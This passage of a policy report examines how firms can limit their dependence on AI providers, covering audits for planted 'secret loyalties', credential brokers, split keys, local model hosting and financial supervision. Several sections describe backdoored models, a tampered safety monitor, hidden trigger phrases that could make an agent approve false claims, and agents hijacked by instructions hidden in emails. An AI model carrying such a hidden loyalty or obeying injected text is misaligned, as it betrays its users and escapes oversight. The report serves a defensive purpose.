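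The report also recommends that no single person be able to alter training data or release a model. In an earlier episode at xAI, in February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee for changing Grok's instructions without approval. If that is true, one person could change Grok's answers to all its users. xAI could read the instructions and reverse the change, but a loyalty in the weights would be much harder to find and remove.

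Approval rules are weaker against executives, who can often override them. Kwon and colleagues say restrictions on access to training should cover executives too. Banerjee suggests monitoring what people ask the AI systems that do a company's research to do, since anyone planting a sophisticated loyalty would probably need AI's help and would have to describe the job in plain language. This monitoring could catch an engineer, but it would catch a chief executive only if the people reading the logs were willing to report their boss.

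Customers could also have different companies' models check one another. Banerjee argues that Claude, Gemini and GPT are unlikely to be loyal to the same person, because that person would have had to tamper with all three. This is a good reason to have a second provider's model review important code, though the customer then has to show the code to two companies. The reviewing model also has to be one the attacker cannot tamper with. Kwon and colleagues cite research in which 32 tampered examples were enough to put a backdoor into a safety monitor.

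Banerjee thinks auditors can also test for loyalty to each likely principal, since there are perhaps 25 high-priority ones, such as heads of AI companies and senior officials in powerful countries. Including every insider with access to training would raise the number to between 500 and 2,000, though neither list would include the wholesaler's competitor. Lamerton and Roger are less optimistic, because an auditor also has to guess what activates the loyalty. If there were 100 plausible conditions for each principal and each combination took 20 automated conversations, the number they used, testing 25 principals would take 50,000 conversations. A large company could manage that, but testing 2,000 principals would take 4 million.

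### Who could check for loyalty to the government?

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to lead much of the defense. Intelligence agencies would test AI companies' security by trying to break in, private firms would try to tamper with models, and the government's standards agency would publish voluntary guidelines.

FAI sees a conflict of interest in relying on the executive branch to evaluate models. Executive agencies have strong reasons to look for loyalty to China or to an AI company, but little reason to look for loyalty to the president or to their own leaders. They also have great power over the companies they would be checking. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of these companies, and other departments control export licenses and enforce antitrust law. FAI points out that officials might never have to ask for a biased model, because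 companies learn to anticipate what their regulators want.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models, and outside investigators examined OpenAI's records after the Hugging Face break-in, so the commentary goes too far in saying that every institution in a position to evaluate such models belongs to the executive branch. But the British institute lost access to models it was testing when the Commerce Department issued its order in June, and the outside investigators worked under conditions they had agreed with OpenAI. Neither could count on access if the government or the company objected.

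FAI wants Congress to give the job to the GAO, which already audits federal agencies, or to a new body outside the president's control. *Conflict of interest*, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman's newsletter version of the commentary, also suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. In the meantime, it calls for independent researchers to test the commercial models that many government offices use. It argues that companies would benefit, because a company under pressure to plant a loyalty could reply that auditors would detect it. However, auditors using current methods would often fail to detect a planted loyalty.

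The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposes that Congress increase funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the executive branch's own AI evaluator, and authorize it to carry out "the Administration's AI priorities." The proposal is about preparing the government for AI in general, and a well-funded center could be good at finding foreign tampering. But an agency with that mission would be badly placed to investigate whether a model secretly favored the administration.

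An auditor that answers to Congress would be more independent, although it might get little support when the president's party controls both chambers. It would need access to weights and training records, which are among a provider's most valuable secrets. FAI acknowledges that officials with enough access to check a model could also use that access to influence how it behaves. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the auditor inspect models and publish its findings, but not order changes to the models.

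## Access escrow: leaving the keys with another party

Access escrow would reduce how much customers need to trust an AI provider, because another party would hold the credentials and allow their use under agreed conditions. Auditors instead try to find out whether the provider's model deserves trust. Companies already sell most of the parts of an escrow system, but nobody seems to have publicly proposed combining them to limit AI providers.

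### Two meanings of escrow

The "AI escrow" that companies sell today has a different purpose, which is to let a customer keep an AI system running without its supplier. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* describes a service in which the supplier deposits copies of its model weights, training data, prompts, agent settings and credentials, and Codekeeper updates them every day. If the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the system, Codekeeper gives the copies to the customer. A customer can negotiate other triggers, such as a steep price rise or the withdrawal of a model version.

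Access escrow protects customers against losing a supplier, but the supplier keeps all the access it had, and there is now another copy of the credentials that somebody could steal. Anthropic and OpenAI also seem unlikely to deposit the weights of their best models. A smaller company that builds on those models could deposit its own prompts and settings, but these would be of little use if the underlying model were no longer available.

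Access escrow, as used here, would take the credentials away from the provider. The nearest published design is Hartman's *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one expired in September. Its broker is a system that sits between agents and the services they use. The draft proposes the broker as a way to contain agents that attackers have hijacked, not as a check on AI providers, but much of the design would work for both.

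### From request to expiry

Suppose the invented wholesaler's hosted agent needs to email a customer about an overdue invoice. With Hartman's broker, it would go through these steps:

1. The agent sends the broker a signed request that identifies the agent, the service, the action it wants to take and how long it needs access.
2. One part of the broker checks the request against the wholesaler's rules. It approves routine requests in under 10 milliseconds and sends riskier ones to an employee. This part cannot reach any credentials.
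3. Another part, which cannot approve anything, uses the stored credential to obtain a new token that covers only this action and lasts for seconds or minutes. If the mail service doesn't offer such tokens, the broker makes the request itself.
4. The broker records each step in a log that neither part can alter. If the log stops working, the broker stops issuing tokens.
5. The token expires, and the agent has to ask again for the next email.

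The agent can include a reason for its request, but the broker ignores the reason when it decides. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could learn to write convincing reasons.

The wholesaler's provider holds 1,501 credentials, and agents use about 200 of them on an ordinary day. Suppose the agents use each of those 200 credentials 12 times in an eight-hour day, and each use requires a new token that lasts one minute. That makes 2,400 minutes of access spread over 480 minutes, so the provider would hold an average of five working tokens at a time. A thief who broke into the provider would find about five tokens that expire within a minute, instead of 1,501 credentials that stay valid for months.

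Short-lived credentials are uncontroversial. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for agents to have credentials that are limited in scope and lifetime and that they cannot pass on. It also calls for cloud companies to tie credentials to a particular computing environment, so that a stolen one would not work elsewhere.

A broker could also cancel all of a provider's access at every customer it served at once. After a break-in like the one at Salesloft, customers would not have to find and cancel each token themselves. Hartman warns that some services remember earlier approvals and may keep accepting a canceled token for a while, which is another reason to make tokens expire quickly. Agents may also have handed part of their work to other agents, so another draft, IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), includes cascading revocation, in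 which canceling one agent's authority also cancels any authority it passed on.

### Who tells the broker what the task is?

A broker designed to contain a hijacked agent can't contain a provider without a change. The hosted agent runs on the provider's machines, so the provider could send requests that look exactly like the agent's. If the rules let the agent read any employee's mailbox when a task requires it, the provider could request all 300 mailboxes, one after another. The broker would log the requests, and a limit on their number would slow the provider down, but each request would look valid.

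The customer therefore has to tell the broker about the task through a channel that the provider doesn't control. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a token that could do this. The user signs it to authorize a particular agent, and it can state what the agent may do and when the permission ends. If the accounts employee signed such a token on a device the provider can't reach, the provider couldn't invent a task in her name.

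South and colleagues want outside services to be able to check whom an agent represents. They suggest that model companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could run the identity service that confirms this. That would be convenient, but in access escrow the provider would be vouching for its own requests.

When an agent runs every night, nobody is present to sign for its access. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet company Cloudflare, has the customer approve a template in advance for each kind of task. A template might let an agent read three tables and post to one chat channel for ten minutes. The agent can request less access than the template allows, but not more. This is reasonable for routine jobs, although somebody has to write each template, and people often grant too much access to avoid complaints later.

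### Parts that companies already sell

Several products keep credentials away from the agent, but many of them leave the credentials with the provider. When Claude works in Slack channels, for example, it runs in a sandbox without keys. According to Anthropic, a separate proxy adds the right key to each outgoing request and blocks requests to addresses the customer has not allowed. This protects the keys from attackers who manipulate Claude, but it doesn't limit Anthropic, which runs the sandbox, the proxy and the store of keys.

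Other arrangements divide these jobs. Anthropic explains that a customer can have it run the model while the cloud company Vercel runs the sandbox, and Vercel's firewall then adds the credentials. Customers that host their own sandbox can run their own proxy instead. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, offers a proxy that keeps the real credential on the customer's machine and gives the agent a placeholder.

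In these arrangements, the provider has no token it could use on its own. Its model still chooses which requests to make, and the proxy adds the key to any request that fits the rules. Hartman recommends giving agents short-lived tokens where possible, because a proxy slows every request and can become a bottleneck. For limiting a provider's access, the proxy seems better because the provider never receives a working credential, but whoever runs the proxy can read everything that passes through it.

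### Customer, company or public body

If the customer runs the broker, no outsider needs to hold the customer's keys, and an attacker would have to break into 1,000 brokers to reach 1,000 firms. Hartman thinks the same design could work on one laptop or across a large company, but a small firm may not have anyone who can maintain the broker. The broker also has to be out of the provider's reach. A coding agent running under a programmer's account could look for passwords in files on the same laptop and bypass the broker, so the firm would need to keep keys off the laptop and block direct connections to its important systems.

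A specialist company could probably run a broker better than most customers could. The password company 1Password sells a vault that manages credentials for employees and agents, and works with Anthropic and OpenAI. ITPro's *AI agents are creating new identity security risks* reports that 1Password planned to add narrow credentials issued at the moment of use. But a broker that needs AI providers to support its product might hesitate to cut one of them off.

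A company that holds many customers' keys also becomes a target, as Salesloft did. In March 2026 attackers hid credential-stealing code in LiteLLM, a program that thousands of companies use to send requests to AI providers. Hartman cites an estimate that they took more than 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. A single broker serving many firms would recreate the concentration of access that escrow was supposed to break up.

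In 2016 Microsoft offered cloud services from German data centers where T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, controlled access to customers' data. A Microsoft engineer who needed access to solve a customer's problem had to ask T-Systems, which granted it to one area for a limited time and watched the engineer work. According to Microsoft, the log went to a location its own staff could not reach. An outside company also had to approve new security certificates, so that Microsoft could not use one to give itself access.

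Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for the service in August 2018 and later set its closing date for October 29, 2021, according to Microsoft's *Welcome to Azure Germany*. Techzine's *Microsoft no longer accepts new customers with stand-alone German cloud service* reports that Microsoft said the service lacked the flexibility and resilience customers wanted. The service was cut off from Microsoft's global network. Microsoft had its own reasons to prefer a single network, but the outcome suggests that customers will not give up much convenience for this kind of protection.

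A less demanding version has survived. With Google Cloud's *Sovereign Controls by Partners*, a partner company stores the encryption keys outside Google. Each time Google needs to decrypt the customer's data, it has to request a key and give a reason, and the customer can refuse.

A public body would have no product to sell and could serve small firms that can't afford a broker. It could also give a government direct access to the systems of every company that used it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department needed Anthropic's cooperation to take two models away from customers, but a government that ran the broker could cut off agents, or read what they read, without asking anyone.

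*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) considers the related question of who should be able to identify the person behind an anonymous agent in China. It defends a system in which the state can do so under some conditions. But it warns that where people mainly fear the state, escrow "concentrates exactly the capability the principal most fears," and it advises against escrow if courts cannot restrain the authority that holds the information. The same advice seems right for credentials, which give the holder much more power than a list of names would.

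### Two keyholders out of three

A customer could avoid relying on any one of these parties by dividing control among several. In a k-of-n arrangement, n parties each hold part of a key, and any k of them can use it together, but fewer cannot. The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to split a secret number this way. To require two parties out of three, the customer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, and gives each party a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two of the points determine the line, and therefore the secret, but one point reveals nothing because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere.

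Suppose the wholesaler, a security company and an industry association each hold a part, and each has a 1 percent chance of being compromised in a given year. If these risks are independent, the chance that somebody can misuse the key is the chance that at least two parties are compromised:

- Exactly two: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.000297
- All three: 0.01³ = 0.000001
- Total: 0.000298, or about 0.03 percent

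The 3 is the number of possible pairs of keyholders. With a single keyholder, the chance would be 1 percent, about 34 times as high.

Requiring all three parties would reduce the chance of misuse to one in a million, but it would also let any one of them stop the work. If each is offline 1 percent of the time, at least one of the three is offline about 3 percent of the time. If only two of the three are required, work stops only when at least two are offline, which at that rate happens about 0.03 percent of the time.

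The low figure depends on the parties failing independently. Suppose all three run the same broker software, and half of each one's 1 percent risk comes from a flaw in it that would expose all three together. The chance of misuse is then at least 0.5 percent, however many parties have to agree. The small chance that two are compromised separately raises it to about 0.51 percent, or 17 times the original result. A shared cloud company or a shared AI model could have the same effect.

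Agents that act as separate parties may depend on the same AI provider, which is easy to overlook. Turnkey, which sells systems for managing digital keys, describes a setup in which a browser agent and a payment agent must both approve before the system releases a customer's card details. If both agents ran on the same provider's model, the provider could compromise both approvals with one change.

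*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) tested requiring approval from two of three signers for actions based on false information. None of these actions went through when fewer than two signers were compromised, and all of them did when two were. The test confirms the mechanism works as designed, but a customer can't learn from it how likely real keyholders are to be compromised.

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) suggests asking for more approvals, from a more varied group, as the risk rises. Some approvers can have a veto. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, goes further and has each party check a different fact. Before an agent could put new software into use, for example, separate services would have to confirm that the tests had passed, that two people had approved the change and that a scan had found no serious flaws. Each confirmation applies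 to one request and soon expires. At the wholesaler, the warehouse could confirm that a customer had returned the goods before the broker allowed a refund. The warehouse would sign its confirmation, and a provider that had altered the model could not fake that signature.

Splitting keys also has a practical limit, because most online services expect a complete token, so some machine has to hold one, at least briefly. Hartman accepts that a broker which obtains short-lived tokens must hold the underlying credential in memory for a moment, and rates a break-in there as the most serious threat to the design. Splitting a key among three holders adds little protection if they all release their parts to one badly protected machine.

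### Harm within the rules

A broker can check whether an agent has permission to send email much more easily than whether it should send a particular message. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an ordinary permission to send email does not specify the task, the recipient or what the message may contain. Better rules could name the recipient, but still wouldn't catch the wholesaler's agent adding 3 percent to its quotes for one hospital chain, or writing slightly worse code. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent could also split a harmful plan into steps that are each legitimate.

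Spying is even harder to prevent with escrow. An agent has to read email to answer it, and the agent's model runs on the provider's servers. Silverlock's design can block an agent from contacting outside addresses once it has read protected data. This would stop a hijacked agent from sending the data to a stranger, but the provider would already have it. Escrow would limit the provider to material that its agents had a reason to open. At the wholesaler, this might protect years of old email in idle mailboxes, but not the messages agents read today.

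Access escrow mainly removes one of the provider's six levers, the use of stored tokens. It also limits what an altered model could do. The provider could still read its own logs and cut off service.

Human approval could catch some of the harm that rules miss, but people can check only a small share of requests. At 30 seconds per request, the wholesaler's employees would need 20 hours a day to check all 2,400 daily requests and 24 minutes to check 2 percent of them. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue," in which people who see too many requests approve them without reading them. Hartman proposes testing approvers with harmless requests that look suspicious, which might keep them alert but would also annoy them.

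Most approvals would therefore have to be automatic, even with three keyholders. If all three buy the same product and copy the wholesaler's rules into it, they will all approve the same bad request. Requiring three approvals would then protect against a thief who stole one key, but add almost no protection against a provider that stayed within the rules.

A broker can also fail. Hartman's stops issuing tokens whenever an essential part breaks, so an outage at a large broker could halt agents at every customer. The draft allows two people acting together to bypass the checks in an emergency, for 30 minutes by default, with a review afterwards. It also lists the risk that managers under pressure will create unofficial ways around the broker, which seems likely if an outage stops a company from sending invoices.

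### The Clipper chip and key escrow

Governments have proposed leaving keys with a third party before, but for a different purpose. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police listen with legal authorization. The government would keep a key to every chip, split between the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a part of the Treasury Department. Investigators would need both halves, a two-of-two arrangement.

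Civil liberties groups and technology companies objected, and few people bought phones with the chip. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, also found a technical flaw. Each call carried a block of data that let investigators identify the right key, but only a 16-bit checksum protected the block. A user could try the 65,536 possible values until a fake block passed, and then make encrypted calls that the police could not unlock. The government gave up on the chip within a few years.

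The argument returned when officials in the United States and Britain asked for access to encrypted phones and messages. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Abelson, Anderson and 13 other security experts, makes three main objections. Such access would require companies to keep keys that secure systems now delete after use. It would make systems more complicated and so more likely to contain flaws. It would also create stores of keys that criminals and foreign spies would try to steal. The paper cites a case in Greece in which intruders turned on the wiretapping functions built into a phone company's equipment and listened to the prime minister and about 100 other people.

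The last two objections apply to access escrow almost unchanged. A broker is complicated and would attract the same thieves. The experts also asked which governments would get access to a system used around the world. A broker with customers in many countries would face the same question, since each country's courts could order it to open accounts.

But the Clipper chip gave the government a way to listen to conversations that only the two callers could otherwise hear. With hosted agents, an outside company, the AI provider, already holds the customer's access tokens, and escrow would move them to a broker with less reason to use them. If the provider kept copies, escrow would only add another place to steal them from, so customers would have to cancel the old tokens and issue new ones to the broker.

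A leaked credential is also easier to replace than a leaked decryption key. Once a decryption key leaks, somebody who has recorded years of encrypted calls can decrypt all of them. Once a leaked token is canceled, it gives no further access, although the thief keeps whatever they have already taken. Unlike Clipper, access escrow doesn't require everyone to use one design chosen by the government. A firm could choose its own broker, or run one itself, and leave if it lost confidence in the holder. If a government made one public broker compulsory, firms would lose that choice, and the old objections to Clipper would apply with more force because the broker's keys could be used to change a company's records as well as read them.

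## Running models on the customer's own machines

Access escrow would take the credentials away from an AI provider, but the provider would still receive whatever its agents read, because the model runs on the provider's servers. Under local execution, the model runs on hardware the customer controls. This became much more practical in 2026. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones, and Google and Amazon now install closed models in customers' buildings. But the customer takes on more work, often gets an older model, and still has to trust whoever trained it.

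### A local program with a remote model

A program installed on a customer's machine can still rely on a model that runs elsewhere. Anthropic describes Claude Code as running locally, but only the program does. According to Anthropic, organizations also install Claude Science, a research tool, on computers they control, and it calls Anthropic's models in the same way.

Claude Code sends some information to Anthropic even when a firm uses it with a model hosted by another company. Before the program fetches a web page, it sends the site's hostname to Anthropic to check it against a blocklist. It doesn't send the full address or the page's contents, and the firm can turn the check off.

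Microsoft offers a version of Claude "Hosted on Azure," its cloud service. Anthropic says that it, rather than Microsoft or the customer, operates this version, despite what the label suggests. It also says that the model runs outside the customer's own part of Azure and that Anthropic receives usage data and any content its safety systems flag. A firm can test whether a model runs on its own premises by disconnecting the building from the internet and seeing whether the agent still answers.

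### Downloaded models and installed models

The simplest way for a firm to run a model locally is to download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. The developer never receives the firm's prompts and cannot alter or withdraw the firm's copy. If the Commerce Department had sent its June 2026 letter to the developer of an open-weight model, firms that had already downloaded the model could have kept using it. A firm can also check that its copy is identical to everyone else's, so a developer could not secretly give one customer a different version.

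A supplier can also install a closed model in the customer's data center. Google sells its Gemini models this way in two versions, one of which is air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported on October 30 that Gemini 3.5 Flash was generally available on the air-gapped version. Google had released that model in May and by October was selling a newer generation, Gemini 4, so air-gapped customers were months behind too.

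The other version stays connected to Google. It runs on hardware that Google manages in the customer's data center, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*. Google advertises "zero-touch" updates for on-premises Gemini, which are convenient but let Google change the model.

Amazon announced a similar service for Claude and OpenAI's models in December 2026. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), regulated industries can run Claude inside their own data centers. The customer provides the building, power and cooling, and AWS supplies and runs the equipment, which it calls AI Factory. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that prompts and answers stay on the premises, but AWS manages the equipment through a link to its public cloud. Installation normally takes three to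 six months once the building is ready.

Google also plans to offer Gemini through Google Cloud Dedicated, which local partners operate for customers in Europe and elsewhere, but it has not announced a launch date. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) reports that the local operator could block updates and keep the system running for up to 12 months after losing all contact with Google. That would give customers time to find another supplier, and Anthropic's customers did not have that time in June.

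### Attestation, step by step

*OpenPcc* (2026) explains that a company hosting a model can normally read everything customers send, because it controls both the hardware and the software. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this without moving the model. The processor isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine and its administrators. It also produces signed evidence of which program it is running, which is called attestation. The customer doesn't control the hardware, so this is local execution only in a loose sense.

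Apple built Private Cloud Compute for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, it works roughly like this:

1. Apple finishes a version of the server software and calculates its measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. Apple enters the measurement in a public log, from which nobody can remove it without detection.
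2. When a server starts, a security chip allows it to load only code that Apple has approved. The chip also protects the server's private keys, so that nobody can copy them.
3. The server gives the phone its public key, the measurement of the software it is running and a certificate showing that its hardware passed inspection.
4. The phone checks the certificate and looks for the measurement in the public log. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.
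5. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it.
6. The server runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the request. Apple left out remote login and general-purpose logging, so its staff have no ordinary way to see the data.

Apple also makes it hard to single out a user. An outside company relays each request to hide the phone's internet address, and the machine that chooses the servers has no information identifying the user. A similar system for businesses would make it harder for a provider to briefly switch one customer to an altered model. But a firm's documents usually contain its name, so a model with a hidden tendency could still recognize the firm.

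Attestation proves which software is running, but outside researchers have to examine that software to judge whether it is harmless. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a version after logging it. The guarantees are also limited because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, according to *PCC* (2024), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits. If Apple were dishonest, it could certify a server that reported a false measurement.

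Apple has since extended the system to Google's data centers, using Nvidia and Intel chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation for the components most able to leak data now relies on at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest vendor should not be enough to fake it. But Apple still decides which software its devices will trust and writes the checking program on the phone. A firm that wanted protection from its AI provider would need a checking program that the provider did not write.

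Someone with physical access, such as a provider that owns the data center, can also attack the chips. In October 2025 academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD servers. In some cases these included attestation keys.

### Which levers disappear

Three of the provider's six levers depend mostly on who runs the agent program: changing hidden instructions, updating the client program and using stored tokens. A firm that writes its own agent and keeps its own credentials removes these three even if it uses a hosted model. Running the model locally affects the other three.

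| Can the supplier... | Open-weight model on the firm's servers | Closed model, air-gapped | Closed model, connected | Confidential computing at the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the model? | No | Only if the customer installs a new version | Yes, if it manages the updates | Yes, but a public log would record the change |
| Read logs? | No | No | No, if the isolation works | No, if the isolation works |
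| Cut off service? | No, but it can stop releasing new versions | Not immediately, but it can refuse new versions | Probably | Yes |

### Risks that remain

Running Orion on their own servers didn't protect SolarWinds' customers, because they installed the tampered update themselves. Local models and the software that runs them also need updates. A firm might, for example, connect its agents to a local model through LiteLLM, a program in which attackers hid credential-stealing code in March 2026.

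The weights may also contain a hidden behavior that audits miss and that a phrase in an email could trigger. If thousands of firms downloaded the same model, the same phrase could trigger the behavior at all of them. Running models locally therefore removes the provider's central control but not the risk of many firms depending on the same model.

An attacker can also hijack a local agent with instructions hidden in an email or a problem report, as happened with Cline's agent. The agent has the same permissions wherever its model runs, and with a local model the firm has to detect the attack on its own.

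### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days each open-weight model trails the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any model, 368.

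Other measurements put the gap at several months. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may better predict how a model will do on a firm's own work.

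The gap also changes quickly. When Kimi came out in October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' separate Intelligence Index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Six weeks later it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

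Open models' lag of a few months behind closed ones may not matter for routine work, since firms were happily using closed models of that quality a few months ago. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread mostly in repetitive tasks such as back-office automation, while closed companies may gain an advantage by training on feedback from their users. The lag matters more in security, where a firm's attackers may be using the newest models.

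### Hardware and price

AI companies charge by the token, here meaning a fragment of a word rather than a credential. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. For the best open models, these prices do not support Messer's argument that the price gap between closed and open models has stayed enormous. Kimi is also wordy, producing 150 million tokens in a standard set of tests against a median of 87 million for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

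Those prices are for using Kimi on Moonshot's servers, but a firm that runs the model itself has to buy the hardware. Kimi K3, the version before K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2 terabytes of fast memory, so one server could hold the model, though a busy firm would need several. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 5.6 terabytes and need at least three servers.

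KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* (2026) found no published price for Claude in the customer's data center. A firm also needs staff who can run the system. In Forlini's *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (2026), the security executive Rob Gregory describes the choice as "trading control for responsibility."

### Weight theft, misuse and Chinese models

The risk of theft gives providers a strong reason not to let customers hold their models' weights, since every data center with a copy is another place to steal them from. Weights are very expensive to produce, and a 1.4-terabyte set fits on a portable drive. A thief could run the model without paying, train it to drop its safeguards and study it for weaknesses.

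Confidential computing can protect the provider and the customer from each other. Сизов (2026), in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, reports that AWS's new Nitro v7 hardware keeps both AWS and Anthropic out of customers' data, and that Amazon calls it one reason Anthropic agreed to local deployment. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a machine with eight Nvidia chips from which Gemini disappears when the machine is unplugged. But attacks like TEE.fail are a serious concern in these arrangements, because a customer who might steal the model has physical access to the machine. The protection also prevents honest customers from examining the weights.

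Commercial pressure, however, is pushing providers to install their models on customers' machines. When Anthropic began keeping Fable and Mythos conversations for 30 days, many companies had an "almost allergic reaction," a consultant told Forlini. A provider that refuses local installation may lose such customers to open-weight models.

When a firm runs an open-weight model on its own machines, nobody outside the firm watches for misuse. Anthropic could catch the Chinese state-backed hackers who used Claude Code in 2025 because their requests went through its servers. If they had used a downloaded model, its developer would have seen nothing. Open-weight models are capable enough for this lack of monitoring to matter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working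 attacks before users had received the fixes. On the other hand, Hugging Face needed an earlier GLM model to investigate a break-in to its own systems because closed models' safeguards had blocked its staff.

GLM, like Kimi, is a Chinese model. Running a Chinese model locally addresses the most obvious worry, that its developer will hand over a customer's prompts, because the developer never receives them. It does not rule out tampering during training, although there is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has planted a secret loyalty in a leading model. A firm that prefers an American model can use Amazon Ergo, which by Raschka's measure puts it 84 days further behind. That delay seems acceptable for a firm that handles sensitive data, but an American developer's weights could contain a hidden behavior too.

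### A bank's choice

Suppose a bank wants an agent to handle 20,000 disputed card payments a day. The agent reads the customer's complaint and account history and proposes a decision. The bank wrote the agent program itself and keeps the credentials, so it only has to choose between running Claude Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's servers and Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers. All the numbers in this example are invented except the model prices.

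Each case uses 100,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output. At Opus 5.5's prices of $4 and $20 per million, a day's work costs $8,000 for input and $2,000 for output, or $2.5 million over 250 working days. To run Kimi, the bank buys four servers at $500,000 each and uses them for four years, which costs $500,000 a year. Six engineers cost $1.2 million a year, and power and space cost $150,000. The total is $1.85 million, so the local model saves $650,000 a year.

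A small difference in quality could use up most of the saving. If Opus gets 1 percent of cases wrong and Kimi 1.5 percent, Kimi makes 100 more mistakes a day. If each takes $20 of staff time to correct, the extra mistakes cost $500,000 a year. The saving also depends on volume. With 5,000 cases a day, Opus would cost only $625,000 a year, while the bank would still need most of its engineers. Discounts for repeated text could reduce the hosted bill further, since agents resend much of the same text at every step.

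The bank would therefore choose the local model mainly for control. Its customers' account records would stay inside the bank, and neither Anthropic nor a government could take the model away overnight. The tested model would stay the same until the bank replaced it. The main new risk is a hidden trigger in the model. Someone who knew the right phrase could put it in a complaint and have the agent approve a false claim, so the bank should limit the refunds the agent can approve without an employee.

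These advantages probably justify the local model for a large bank with steady, repetitive work. A small bank would do better with the hosted model, though it would have to accept that Anthropic receives its customers' complaints. It could keep a smaller open-weight model ready in case Anthropic cut off its access, but it would have to test that model regularly on real cases to know it could take over.

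## Financial regulators' rules for critical suppliers

The small bank in the last example would keep using a hosted model and would have to trust Anthropic with its customers' complaints. Banks have depended on outside technology companies for years, and financial regulators in the European Union and Britain now supervise some of those companies directly. Neither has yet designated a specialist AI developer for this supervision. The rules are mainly meant to keep services running, but a few would apply to a supplier that deliberately misused its access.

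### How a supplier gets on the list

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial companies to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets use the registers to identify critical suppliers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They consider how important a supplier is to the financial system, whether financial companies use it for essential work and how easily those companies could replace it. The supplier can respond in writing before the authorities decide.

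In November 2025, financial regulators designated 19 companies as critical suppliers. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names eight: AWS, Bloomberg, Google Cloud, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group, Microsoft, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. The others are Accenture, Capgemini, Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, FIS, Interxion, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Oracle and SAP.

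In Britain the Treasury chooses the "critical third parties" after consulting the suppliers and the financial regulators. The legal test, quoted in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), is whether a failure or disruption "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system." The first four designations, of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on July 13, 2026. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on November 17. The Treasury expects the list to stay short.

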